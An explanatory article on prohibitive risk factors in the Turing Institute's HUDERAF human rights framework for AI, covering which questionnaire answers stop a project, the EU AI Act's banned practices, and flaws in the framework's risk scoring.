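# Prohibitive risk factors in the Alan Turing Institute's human rights framework for AI (HUDERAF)

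## What is a prohibitive risk factor, and why was the category created?

A prohibitive risk factor is a feature of an AI project serious enough that the team should not continue unless it redesigns the system. The term is used in the Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework (HUDERAF), which the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, drafted for the Council of Europe in 2021. HUDERAF is a method for the people building an AI system to check it against human rights, from the first plans through to use. It starts with a questionnaire. Most worrying answers lead only to advice about what to examine later, but the few that indicate a prohibitive risk factor produce a message not to proceed.

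### The request from the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is a human rights organisation of European states and is separate from the European Union. Its treaties include the European Convention on Human Rights and conventions on data protection, cybercrime and biomedicine. On 11 September 2019, its Committee of Ministers asked an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

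CAHAI's first product, the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), treats AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that the harm a system does depends on its data, its purpose, the scale of its use and the organisation and law around it, as well as on its design. A commentary, *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*, quotes CAHAI's position on red lines, the uses of AI that states should not allow. Where an assessment of the particular context finds "significant" or unknown risks, and existing law offers no adequate way to mitigate them, states should consider extra regulation, tight restrictions or, "where essential, a ban or moratorium (red lines)". Because this includes unknown risks, CAHAI was willing to consider a ban before anyone had shown that the harm was likely.

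To turn this into something a project team could use, a sub-group of CAHAI's Policy Development Group circulated a draft paper in May 2021, the Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021). Its method has four steps: identify the rights at stake, assess the impact on them, check what governance mechanisms exist to reduce the risk, and keep evaluating. Two principles were to guide this work. The first is proportionality, which means that only systems with heightened risk go through a full assessment. The second is the "no-harm pre-emptive principle", from which the prohibitive risk factor developed directly. If an assessment finds a high risk that nobody can mitigate immediately, the system should "neither be developed, implemented or used in that form", at least until effective protective measures are in place.

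According to the framework's footnotes, the phrase "in that form" echoes the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, and the reference to bans and moratoria comes from the Conference of INGOs, the Council of Europe's body for international non-governmental organisations. Both make the rule milder than it first looks, because a redesigned system can be proposed again and a moratorium can end.

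The same paper also states that human rights impact assessment has no normative element. On that view, an assessment only identifies harm, and others must decide whether the system should be abandoned, because weighing benefits against harms is a job for national authorities. This is hard to reconcile with using an assessment to tell developers not to build a system.

The Policy Development Group discussed the draft on 27 May 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) of that meeting, CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin, urged members to go further and produce a concrete model, which other international bodies had not yet done, and the group backed the idea of a checklist of questions. The Turing Institute's proposal, the *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, reached the Council of Europe that September, and David Leslie and five colleagues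 published it in February 2022. Sources differ slightly on who requested it. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) of the October meeting names the CAHAI Secretariat, whereas its *HUDERIA Methodology* (2024) names the Policy Development Group. The October report was written closer to the event. It also lists Leslie, the proposal's lead author, as a member of CAHAI's Bureau, so he knew the committee's thinking firsthand.

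### Where the questionnaire fits

HUDERAF has four parts. The Preliminary Context-Based Risk Analysis (PCRA) is the opening questionnaire and gives a first indication of what could go wrong. In the Stakeholder Engagement Process, the team works out whom the system affects and how closely to involve them. The impact assessment is a fuller examination of possible harms, in which the affected people take part. The 2021 proposal calls it HUDERIA, a name the Council of Europe now uses for its whole guidance. The assurance case, HUDERAC, is a structured argument, with evidence, that the project has met its goals.

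Prohibitive risk factors appear in the PCRA, so a team meets them early. Before answering any questions, the team writes a Project Summary Report, which covers the system's purpose, domain and data, its stakeholders, the rights it might affect, and who is responsible for what. The most important stakeholders are the rights-holders, the people whose human rights the system may affect. The team bases the first version of the report on the organisation's own planning documents and desk research, then revises it later with input from stakeholders.

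The team then turns to Section 1 of the PCRA, on risk factors. Its questions cover the sector, the law, data, model design, the role of human users and particular rights. Many can be answered yes, no or unsure. A team that answers "unsure" usually gets a message with instructions to find out the answer before taking any further steps, with help from experts and stakeholders where appropriate, and then to correct the form.

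Section 2 has forty prompts, each describing a possible harm such as humiliation or discrimination. The team estimates each harm's likelihood, from unlikely (1) to very likely (4), or marks the harm as not applicable (0). The PCRA combines that estimate with the harm's worst-case gravity and the number of people affected into a score called the risk index number. Simple if-then rules then generate a report for the team, matching each answer in Section 1 to a prewritten message and each harm in Section 2 to a level of risk.

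The PCRA has four purposes. The first, a precautionary one, is to indicate what a team must do in advance to prevent harm when a project poses "unacceptable risk to impacted rights-holders". The others are to identify the risk factors, direct the team to specific actions in the later stages, and help it keep its effort in proportion to the danger. The PCRA thus combines CAHAI's two guiding principles in one form, which eases the tension in the May draft. The impact assessment itself can remain an inquiry into harm because the instruction to stop comes before it.

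### Risk factors and their classes

HUDERAF takes the term "risk factor" from medicine and public health, and cites earlier uses of it in research on violence, mental disorders and delinquency. In the framework, a risk factor is any technical, social, historical, legal, economic or political characteristic of a project's context that precedes harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law and is associated with a higher likelihood of that harm. Teams should anticipate risk factors because they correlate with harm, even though they may not cause it.

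Question 4 shows why the difference between correlation and cause matters. Under this question, a history of heavy regulation in the sector counts as a risk factor. That makes sense as a correlation, since legislators presumably regulated medicine and aviation heavily because mistakes there can do serious harm, and the same is true of mistakes involving a new system. It would be odd as a causal claim, because regulation exists to protect people.

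HUDERAF emphasizes context because, like CAHAI, it aims to keep its questions as "algorithm neutral" as possible, so that they apply to any kind of AI. The Council of Europe draft of May 2021 illustrates how the risk can change while the technology stays the same. In its example, a treasury department uses a system to spot money laundering. If the operator feeds the system ordinary transactions instead of suspicious ones, it starts to reveal how companies and individuals manage their money.

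HUDERAF divides risk factors by how much control a team has over them. Circumstantial factors arise outside the project, from its technical, social, legal or political surroundings. Modifiable factors arise from how people produce and use the system, so the team has more control over them. By these definitions, a history of discrimination in the sector would be circumstantial and poor data labelling would be modifiable.

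The boundary is less clear in the form itself. Question 10 concerns how many rights-holders the system would affect if the project scaled as well as it could. HUDERAF labels the higher answers circumstantial, although a team surely has some control over how far its product spreads. The label is best read as a rough guide to where a problem comes from, not as a finding that the team can do nothing about it.

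The other division is by seriousness, and here there are three classes:

- **Moderate** risk factors go with risks that a team can reduce until they are broadly acceptable. The regulated sector of question 4 is one. The message advises the team to consider what compliant and reasonable practice looks like in that sector, and to concentrate on accountability and transparency in its assurance case.
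- **Major** risk factors go with significant risks that a team can reduce until they are tolerable. Question 2 is whether the sector includes vulnerable groups, or groups with protected characteristics, whom the system may significantly or disproportionately affect. A yes is a major circumstantial factor, and it directs the team to fairness and non-discrimination in both the impact assessment and the assurance case.
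- **Prohibitive** risk factors trigger the precautionary principle and call for action to prevent the harm before it can happen.

A prohibitive factor, unlike a moderate or major one, changes what the team is supposed to do next. Moderate and major factors differ in degree, and the project continues in both cases. The messages for both give advice for the impact assessment, followed by goals for the assurance case.

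### Precaution, and the definition taken apart

The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the evidence is certain. It developed in environmental and health policy, and HUDERAF traces its version to the Rio Declaration and the Maastricht Treaty (both 1992), the Wingspread Statement (1998), and a European Commission communication from 2000. HUDERAF interprets the principle to mean that where there is uncertainty but reasonable ground for concern, the level of protection should put human and environmental health and safety first.

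These sources differ in how much precaution they require. The weak form of the principle only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. The strong form requires whoever wants to go ahead to prove that the activity is safe. HUDERAF favours "moderate precaution", in line with the Commission, and also adopts the Commission's view that precaution belongs inside a structured analysis of risk, made up of assessment, management and communication. The PCRA supports the assessment, and the assurance case mainly supports management and communication.

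To stop any project, a framework built on risk factors needs a principle that allows stopping without proof of harm, because answers on a questionnaire cannot provide that proof. HUDERAF defines a risk factor as a correlate of harm, so a team that finds one has not shown that its system will hurt anybody.

Under HUDERAF's test for stopping, a team should act in advance when the "severity, scale, and irremediableness" of a possible harm outweigh the available means of reducing or mitigating it. Severity is how grave the harm would be. CAHAI's drafters seem to use "scale" to mean how widely it would spread. Irremediableness is how far beyond repair it would be. These terms are easy to misread because the UN human rights office uses "scale" for gravity and "scope" for the number of people affected, and HUDERAF follows the UN elsewhere.

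A risk factor is major rather than prohibitive if the team can reduce the risk enough, so gravity alone does not make a factor prohibitive. An AI system with a primary function in healthcare could kill someone, but question 1 treats that function as a major factor, on the view that a team can bring such risks down to a tolerable level.

This definition is close to CAHAI's pre-emptive principle but differs in two ways. CAHAI asked whether anyone could mitigate a high risk immediately, which is nearly a yes-or-no question. The word "outweigh" in HUDERAF's definition calls for a comparison, so a team might have real safeguards and still fall short because the remaining harm is so large. CAHAI also reserved pre-emptive measures for applications that combined the biggest risks with the least benefit. HUDERAF's definition leaves out benefit, so a very useful system gets no more leeway than a trivial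 one. This fits the framework's position that no quantified cost-benefit analysis can capture risks to human rights.

Certain answers on the form trigger a prohibitive factor automatically, so the authors must have done the balancing that the definition seems to call for beforehand, and for whole types of project at once. Irremediableness fits this approach especially poorly. The worst level on the PCRA's gravity scale includes irreversible injury, but HUDERAF leaves remediability as a separate question until the impact assessment, when affected people can speak to it. A team may therefore have to stop before anyone has examined, for its own project, one of the three things that are supposed to justify stopping. That is defensible for a precautionary screen, which is meant to act early on little information, but it makes the result depend heavily on which answers the authors chose as triggers.

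They were reluctant to claim that choice as their own. In working notes to the Policy Development Group, they wrote that they had done their best to reflect CAHAI's latest positions on open questions such as red lines and the triggers of the precautionary principle. They wanted to give the committee a structure for its own policy decisions, "rather than to put forward any policy innovations as such", and they invited reviewers to correct any category that did not match those positions.

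This seems sincere, but it can only be partly right. CAHAI generally held that some risks are bad enough to justify a ban, but these issues were still open when the authors wrote. Somebody had to decide which answers on the form would trigger a stop, and the authors acknowledged in the same notes that they had made interpretive choices. The committee never ratified those choices. When Leslie presented the proposal on 11 October 2021, the Secretariat described it as a reference document to stimulate debate. According to the Council of Europe minutes, the group took note of it and might develop its ideas under CAHAI's successor.

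## Which answers stop a project, and what would lift the stop?

Six questions in the PCRA can stop a project. Questions 3 and 7 concern the law: whether the project has a legal basis, and whether the European Union bans systems of that kind. Questions 50, 51, 52 and 59 concern design: whether a human can intervene, whether people can opt out, whether they know about the system and agree to it, and whether they can find out how it profiles them. These are the numbers on the form, which differ from those in the guide's overview.

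HUDERAF treats the legal stops as circumstantial and the design stops as modifiable. A team can usually lift a design stop by adding the missing safeguard and keeping much the same system. To lift a legal stop, it must show that the project is lawful or plan a different one, because it cannot change the law.

### No legal basis, or a banned system

Question 3 is whether the team has assessed the law in its sector and determined that it can lawfully build and use the system. A "no" stops the project. Suppose a city council wants to combine tax, school and health records to predict which families will fall into debt. If no law allows the council to combine the records for that purpose, it should not proceed. To lift the stop, the council has to establish, with help from experts where appropriate, that both the project and its reason for processing the data are lawful. If the experts find no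 legal basis, the council can drop the record-matching or wait for new legislation.

A team may answer "no" because it has studied the law and found its project illegal, or because it has not checked. The message is the same in both cases, but a team that has not checked might be able to lift the stop in a week by consulting a lawyer, without changing the system.

Question 3 is also the only one of the six whose message doesn't give harm as a reason. In the other five, the stated reason is that the system poses too high a risk to the people affected. Presumably lawfulness seemed to need no further defence. Lawfulness is also a basic condition in human rights law. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with someone's private life only "in accordance with the law".

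Question 7 is whether the system is on the list of prohibited systems in the EU's AI regulation, and here a "yes" stops the project. The reason given is that such systems may "catastrophically, critically, or seriously harm" people's integrity or rights, so nobody should develop or implement them "in that form". The European Parliament's summary of the regulation, as first proposed, gives the example of toys with voice assistants that encourage children to do dangerous things. A manufacturer could presumably lift the stop by changing the toy so that it no longer does this.

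The message for question 7 gives two different conditions for lifting the stop, which looks like a drafting leftover. The team may return once it has confirmed that the system will be lawful, or once the system is no longer on the list. A system can be off the list and still break data protection or discrimination law, so the team also needs to answer question 3.

The list was still a proposal when the Turing Institute submitted HUDERAF in September 2021. The European Commission had proposed it that April, and the bans did not apply until February 2025. The Council of Europe also has members outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey, where a purely domestic project has never been subject to the list. HUDERAF therefore borrowed the EU's judgement about which systems are unacceptable, as well as its law, which fits its aim of not drawing red lines of its own.

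### How the EU list has changed

Question 7 refers to the EU list instead of copying it, so the question stays current when the EU changes the list. The April 2021 draft of the EU AI Act had four bans, and *Article 5* of the Act as adopted in 2024 had eight. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

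| Practice | Commission draft, April 2021 | Article 5, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating behaviour | Subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques; the harm must be significant |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Vulnerability due to age or disability | Also covers a person's social or economic situation |
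| Social scoring | By public authorities or on their behalf | By public or private bodies |
| Live biometric identification in public places, for law enforcement | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with revised exceptions |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime, solely from profiling or personality traits | Not on the list | Banned |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | Not on the list | Banned |
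| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Not on the list | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion | Not on the list | Banned, with a few exceptions |
| Generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | Not on the list | Banned |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Not on the list | Banned |

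The list began to change almost as soon as HUDERAF was finished. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text dated 29 November 2021, extended the ban on social scoring to private actors. The Council of the European Union represents the governments of EU member states and is not part of the Council of Europe. The final Act kept this change. According to Recital 31, which explains the ban, scoring by public or private actors may lead to discrimination and exclude certain groups.

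The rules on emotion recognition changed more. The opening article of the draft regulation, reproduced with Italian comments in the Council of the European Union's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), mentions emotion recognition and biometric categorisation only as subjects for transparency rules. A call centre that planned in 2021 to infer its employees' moods from their voices could truthfully have answered "no" to question 7. The same project would now have to stop unless it had a medical or safety purpose.

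The EU can add or remove a ban only by passing legislation, as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to amend the list, largely because the bans had only just begun to apply. Lawmakers still added two bans in July 2026. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union cite the spread of "nudification" apps and of systems that generate child sexual abuse material as the reason.

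The two new bans work differently from most of the older ones. A company may not market a system intended to produce the banned material. It also may not market a general-purpose image generator if three things are true:

- The banned material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
- Producing it takes no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

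If an image generator is on the list because it lacks safeguards, its company can get it off by adding them. HUDERAF calls this stop circumstantial, but here changing the design can lift it. The safeguards could include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output.

The depicted person's explicit consent takes an intimate image outside the ban, so the usual description of the list is slightly wrong. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, describes the ten bans as having no compliance route and states that no consent can make a banned practice lawful.

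A longer list with more conditions also makes question 7 harder to answer. In 2021, a team could compare its plan with four paragraphs, but now it may have to judge whether its safeguards are adequate or whether its emotion detector really serves safety. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, advises that applying Article 5 requires assessing each case individually.

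### The four design questions

A team can lift each of the remaining stops and keep the purpose of its system. Depending on the stop, it has to add a person who can intervene, a way out, notice and consent, or an explanation. To see how the first three differ, suppose a welfare agency is building a system that looks for errors in benefit claims and suspends payments.

**Question 50**, on human control, applies to systems with a high level of automation or "operational 'autonomy'" that could harm people's integrity or rights. The project stops if the team will not include any mechanism for human control. The mechanism could be a human in the loop, who approves each decision before it takes effect, or a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in.

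If the welfare system suspends payments by itself, a mistake could leave a family without money for food. The agency could lift the stop by having officials either approve every suspension or monitor the suspensions and reverse the wrong ones. It would also have to work out how to show this control in its assurance case.

The question doesn't specify how much control is enough. The Commission's 2021 draft was more precise. It required the person overseeing a high-risk system to be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it. An official who approves hundreds of suspensions a day on the system's word is technically in the loop, but would not meet most of these requirements. The draft's criteria are a better guide to whether a redesign should lift the stop.

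The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a similar oversight duty, but that duty does not apply yet. Under the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for listed uses, which include decisions on welfare benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A team following HUDERAF today would have to provide human control that the Act does not yet require.

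Under **question 51**, a project stops if people cannot opt out of the system and turn to a human. This choice belongs to the claimant, whereas the human control in question 50 belongs to the agency. Question 51 covers any system, highly automated or not, that interacts with people in ways that could harm their dignity or their physical, psychological or moral integrity. These people are both the system's users and those about whom it helps to make decisions.

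Suppose the agency makes claimants contest a suspension through a chatbot, with no way to reach a caseworker. If an official monitors the process, the project could pass question 50, but it would still fail question 51. To lift the stop, the agency must offer an opt-out that is both available and accessible. A phone number that is hard to find on the website would not meet that standard. The agency must also demonstrate the opt-out in its assurance case and pay close attention to dignity in the impact assessment.

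This remedy could be expensive. An opt-out is of little use unless there are enough caseworkers for the people who use it, and the agency may have wanted the chatbot so that it could employ fewer caseworkers. HUDERAF is stricter here than the Commission's 2021 draft, which treated people's inability to opt out of an outcome as one consideration in deciding whether to add a type of system to the high-risk list. Developers could still sell high-risk systems if they met certain requirements.

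**Question 52** has the same harm condition as question 51 but covers only direct interaction. The project stops if people will not know about the interaction in advance or cannot give "meaningful and informed consent" to it. If the chatbot introduces itself as Anna from the benefits office and claimants assume that Anna is a person, they do not know that they are interacting with an AI system and cannot give informed consent to it.

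Telling claimants that Anna is an AI system would fix only half of the problem, because they must also be able to agree or refuse. Someone who needs the money can hardly refuse if the chatbot is the only way to get it back. The agency would therefore need the human alternative from question 51 before it could honestly claim consent under question 52. Freedom and autonomy, as well as dignity, need close attention in the impact assessment.

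Consent can also be impossible to get, as when a patient arrives at hospital unconscious, but question 52 has no exception for emergencies. The recitals to the EU's new ban on intimate images allow doctors to use the systems it covers exceptionally, for diagnosis and treatment, when a patient cannot consent. A similar exception would have improved question 52, because some medical projects could never truthfully answer "yes" to it.

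**Question 59: information about profiling.** The last stop concerns systems designed to curate content for individuals, profile them, predict things about them or steer their behaviour. The project stops if the people affected cannot obtain sufficient information from the data controller, the organisation that decides how and why to process their data. They should be able to find out:

- how the system uses their personal data, and which categories of data it uses
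- the rationale behind its output, in plain, non-technical language
- the purpose of the profiling, prediction, curation or steering
- what kinds of people or organisations may receive their data, their profile or the results

Unlike questions 50 to 52, question 59 does not depend on any possibility of harm. It covers a news app that chooses articles for each reader as well as a system that predicts fraud. If the app's publisher will not explain why readers see what they see, the publisher should stop, even if the worst result would be a dull selection of articles. This is hard to reconcile with HUDERAF's definition of a prohibitive risk factor, which depends on the severity of the possible harm. The reasoning may have been that any system for targeting individuals carries a hidden risk of manipulation, but the message does not include that argument.

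The remedy is to consult data protection experts and then provide clear, accessible and sufficient information. For most of the list, the organisation can do this by writing down what it already knows. The rationale is harder to provide, since a publisher that uses a complex model may not be able to explain in plain language why the model recommended a particular article. The publisher might then have to switch to a simpler model, but it could keep steering its readers, because question 59 requires only that they can find out about the steering.

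The message for question 59 also lacks a label, whereas the other five include the words "prohibitive circumstantial risk factor" or "prohibitive modifiable risk factor". The omission is probably a mistake. "Prohibitive modifiable" is the obvious reading, because the reason given is the same as for questions 51 and 52, that the system poses too high a risk "for you to proceed", and the remedy is a change of design. But the PCRA's final report sorts answers by class, and a tool built literally from the template would have no class for this one.

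### What happens if the team is unsure

All six questions allow the answer "unsure". For questions 3, 50, 51, 52 and 59, that answer produces a message beginning with "STOP", as does the answer that reveals the problem. For question 7, a team that is unsure must determine whether the system is on the prohibited list. The team therefore has to pause even when nobody has established that the risk factor is present, which is a direct application of the precautionary principle.

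A team that is unsure about question 3 must find out whether the project has a legal basis. Under questions 51, 52 and 59, an unsure team must find out whether people will be able to opt out, give consent or get the information, and must redesign the system if they will not. Under question 50, it must determine how to ensure human control, so the message already treats that control as required.

An instruction at the top of the form seems to conflict with this. HUDERAF advises a team that is unsure of an answer to mark it as unsure and "move forward to the next question". The two instructions are compatible if the team can continue through the questionnaire while the project stays stopped. The welfare agency could then finish the form and see all its open questions at once, but it would not start building until it had the answers.

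The design questions also have a "not applicable" option, which produces no message. Questions 3 and 7 do not have this option, since every project needs a legal basis and every system is either on the EU list or not. For questions 50 to 52, a team may choose "not applicable" if it believes its system could not harm anyone in the ways described. It has to make that judgement before the impact assessment, in which the people affected could dispute it.

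## How much force does a stop have, and what does it miss?

A stop halts a project only if the team decides to obey it. When an answer reveals a prohibitive risk factor, the team sees a message that ends with a choice. A team that wants to continue with the PCRA "anyway" selects yes, and a team that doesn't should reconsider the project and return once it has fixed the problem. The form does not require a reason, a signature or a manager's approval to continue.

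This is less of a loophole than it sounds, because selecting yes does not lift the stop, as an example in the proposal shows.

### The sample report

The *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* includes a sample of the report that a team receives at the end of the PCRA. The imaginary team has no legal basis for its system and is unsure whether the system is on the EU's prohibited list. (The sample numbers these questions 2 and 6, but they are 3 and 7 on the form.) Both answers appear at the top, under the heading for prohibitive risk factors, with an instruction to deal with them "before you proceed with any other project tasks or activities". This instruction is firmer than the wording on the form because it covers the whole project and there is no longer an option to select yes.

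The rest of the sample reads as if the project will go ahead. It lists two major factors and a moderate one, with advice on each for the impact assessment and the assurance case. It then scores five possible harms. The highest score, a 7, is for loss of life or damage to people's physical, psychological or moral integrity. That counts as high risk, so the team should manage its risks with "full diligence" and involve stakeholders closely throughout.

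The missing legal basis does not affect any of these scores. A manager who turned straight to the scores would see a risky project with a list of things to do, and might not realise that the project could be illegal.

### Who can enforce a stop?

HUDERAF gives no outside body the power to enforce a stop. The same team answers the questions, receives the report and decides what to do about it.

The nearest thing to an outside check is an oversight board, which HUDERAF recommends for projects that could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or longer, if the team rates at least one of the relevant harms as "possible" or worse. (The message for question 11 mentions only effects that last more than 60 years, which looks like another drafting error.) The board should represent the people and communities affected, but the team sets it up and HUDERAF does not give it a veto. The recommendation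 also depends on the project's size and duration, so a small project with three stops would not need a board. Question 60 covers whether public authorities would be able to check the system's compliance with the law, but a "no" is only a major risk factor.

HUDERAF was meant to help organisations comply with a binding legal framework that the Council of Europe was still planning. Enforcement was presumably expected to come from elsewhere, since a questionnaire cannot create a regulator. But HUDERAF itself never became binding, and later Council of Europe guidance calls it an "original proposal".

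A stop has some indirect force, because HUDERAF produces a paper trail. The team keeps dated versions of its Project Summary Report, and its assurance case must contain evidence for what it claims. If a welfare agency ignored the stop about opt-outs, it would have trouble producing evidence of an opt-out later. This would matter only if somebody asked for the evidence and could act if it was missing.

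### The risk index number

The stops come from Section 1 of the PCRA, and the risk index number (RIN) comes from Section 2. Section 2 covers twenty possible harms, with two prompts for each, one on likelihood and one on gravity. The score for each harm is a sum:

**RIN = gravity + people affected + likelihood**

- **Gravity** runs from 1 for moderate or minor harm, through 2 (serious) and 3 (critical), to 4 for catastrophic harm. The team should assume the worst case.
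- **People affected** adds 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million. The figure comes from question 10.
- **Likelihood** runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

Possible scores range from 2.5 to 10. HUDERAF divides them into four bands, and in every band the team should consult experts and stakeholders about the harm.

| RIN | Risk level | What the consultation should settle |
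|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | Low | Whether people broadly accept that the risk is low |
| 5.5 to 6 | Moderate | Whether people broadly accept that the risk is moderate, and whether it is tolerable and reducible |
| 6.5 to 7.5 | High | Whether the risk is tolerable and reducible |
| 8 or more | Very high | Whether the team can reduce the risk enough to make it tolerable, or whether it is unacceptable |

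Even a very high score does not stop a project. The recommendation does not include the obvious next step, which is to abandon or redesign the project if the experts and stakeholders conclude that a risk is unacceptable.

Suppose a benefits system could do critical harm and would affect 200,000 people, and the team judges the harm possible. The score is 3 + 1.5 + 2 = 6.5, which is high. If claimants cannot opt out, the project must also stop. Adding an opt-out lifts the stop, but the score stays at 6.5 unless the team revises its estimates. The worst case is probably as bad as before and the number of people is the same, so the team has little reason to change any estimate except the likelihood. If it now judges the harm unlikely, the score falls to 5.5, which is moderate, and the team should confirm with experts and stakeholders that the probability is low.

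Now suppose a health service plans a system to set medication doses for more than a million patients. The system is lawful and isn't on the EU list. Doctors can override it, and patients have agreed to it, can opt out and can get an explanation of their dose. The team still thinks catastrophic harm is very likely. The score is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, the highest possible, but the project triggers no stop. HUDERAF gives the same general recommendations for high and very high scores, so this project gets the same ones as the benefits system.

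No sensible health service would launch this system, and a medical regulator would probably block it. But it clearly meets HUDERAF's own test for acting in advance, which is that the severity and scale of the harm outweigh the means of reducing it. It doesn't trigger the stops, which apply when safeguards are missing, because it has all of those safeguards.

In their working notes, the authors wrote that they had considered calculating the score from the risk factors in Section 1, and that this might still be attractive if the method in Section 2 proved unsuitable. A smaller fix would be to pause any project that scores 8 or more until the experts and stakeholders have reached a conclusion. This would affect only 13 of the 64 possible combinations of gravity, people affected and likelihood.

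The guide also misapplies its own formula. As an example of its caution in borderline cases, it describes a serious harm that is likely to result from a system affecting up to 10,000 people, and calls the risk high. But the score is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. The authors may have meant a critical harm, which would score 6.5. The difference matters because a team whose highest score is moderate may, after consultation, concentrate on specific risks instead of applying full diligence to all of them.

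### Failings that count only as major

The choice of which six factors stop a project is also open to question. The framework classes several other failings as only major risk factors, though they seem at least as bad.

**Question 8** is whether someone could repurpose the system for a use on the prohibited list. If so, the team should take special precautions to limit the system to its original purpose. The lower rating makes sense because people could misuse almost any flexible system, and a stop would halt too many projects. But the rating is the same whether the misuse is far-fetched or easy for any customer. The EU's new bans on certain image generators are more precise because they depend partly on how foreseeable and easy the misuse is. As a result, some systems that would once have raised only question 8 now fail question 7.

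The ratings for questions 61 and 63 are harder to defend. Question 61 concerns whether people whose rights the system has harmed will know how to complain, get information about how it reached its result, and obtain an effective remedy. Question 63 concerns whether systems used in justice and law enforcement will respect the right to a fair trial, including an independent tribunal and equal opportunities for both sides. A court could answer that it is "not planning to do this" and would receive only advice on what to examine next, the same advice it would get if it hadn't considered the matter. By contrast, a news app that won't explain its recommendations has to stop under question 59.

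A similar problem arises with question 53, which includes people's ability to challenge a decision and have a person review it. The framework treats the lack of this ability as a major risk factor, but the lack of an opt-out as a prohibitive one. For a claimant who has already lost her benefits, a way to challenge the decision is probably more useful than being able to opt out next time.

The best defence of these ratings is that a team should already stop at question 3 if its system violates the right to a fair trial or an effective remedy. The European Convention on Human Rights protects both, so the system would be unlawful. But the team has to notice the problem when it answers question 3, which refers to law and regulation "in the sector or domain". A team without a human rights lawyer might check only the rules for its industry. And if a general question about lawfulness were enough,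 an EU team would hardly need question 7, because every system on the prohibited list is already unlawful in the EU.

Oddly, HUDERAF requires a team that is unsure how to protect the right to a fair trial to find out before taking any further steps, but lets a team that has firmly decided not to protect it move on to the impact assessment.

The RIN also accounts only partly for irreversible harm. It has no separate term for it, but the gravity level rises from temporary harm (level 2) to enduring harm (level 3) and irreversible injury (level 4). In the impact assessment, affected people and the team rate remediability directly, from harms that people can overcome without any problem, such as an annoyance, to harms they may never overcome, such as long-term illness or death.

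By then, however, the answer affects only which harms the team tackles first and how. The team should try to avoid each harm, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier situation, and compensate them only where nothing else works. Avoiding a harm means changing the system or how people build and use it, and the listed options do not include abandoning the project. A team that learns at this stage that its system could do irreversible damage has a strong reason to redesign it, but the framework has no second stop here.

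### Consent and opt-outs in policing and taxation

Some of the stops may also apply too broadly. The opt-out in question 51 and the informed consent in question 52 are reasonable demands for a customer service chatbot, but they are harder to meet in policing and taxation, where the state acts on people whether they agree or not.

Question 51 makes an opt-out more workable by requiring a human alternative rather than an exemption from the law. A taxpayer could ask an official to recalculate a bill that an AI system had produced. But if the tax office uses a system to choose which returns to audit, tax evaders would be the most likely to opt out. Consent is a bigger problem, because police who scan a crowd for a wanted man cannot ask his permission first, and someone under arrest can hardly consent freely.

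HUDERAF accepts elsewhere that the police will use AI. Questions 62 and 63, on justice and law enforcement, cover information, the right to challenge decisions and fair trials, but not consent. The advice on question 56, on personal data, refers to "consent or legitimate basis for processing". Questions 51 and 52 have no such alternative to consent. A police force might avoid them by answering "not applicable", on the ground that its system interacts with camera footage and not with people, but the questions would then fail to protect the people with the least choice.

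The European Convention on Human Rights already lets the state interfere with private life without consent if the interference is lawful and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, allows for such legal considerations through "exclusion factors". HUDERAF could have done something similar by asking public authorities which law allows them to act without consent and what independent check would replace consent.

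### Criticism of the score

The most basic objection to the RIN is that its numbers may not be the kind that can be added. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, ranks things without showing how far apart they are. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that addition is undefined on such a scale, because the numbers are "just placeholders for the class labels". Critical harm scores 3 and minor harm scores 1, but critical harm isn't three times as bad in any measurable sense.

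Krisper also shows that a rating scheme can rank risks in the wrong order. Under an American military standard, a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour would probably rate as a medium risk, and a leak of ten pounds once a week as a high one. Yet the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

HUDERAF cites Krisper's paper and responds to this criticism by saying that its levels are roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a multiple of the amount below it. If each step up means ten times as much, adding the levels amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Multiplying severity by probability is the usual way to calculate risk.

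This works for the number of people, where the boundaries between levels rise tenfold each time. Each level adds only half a point, because the authors deliberately gave gravity and likelihood double weight. If a full point of gravity or likelihood also stood for a tenfold increase, the RIN would rank harms by gravity × likelihood × the *square root* of the number of people. Affecting a hundred times as many people would then raise the RIN only as much as moving from "unlikely" to "possible".

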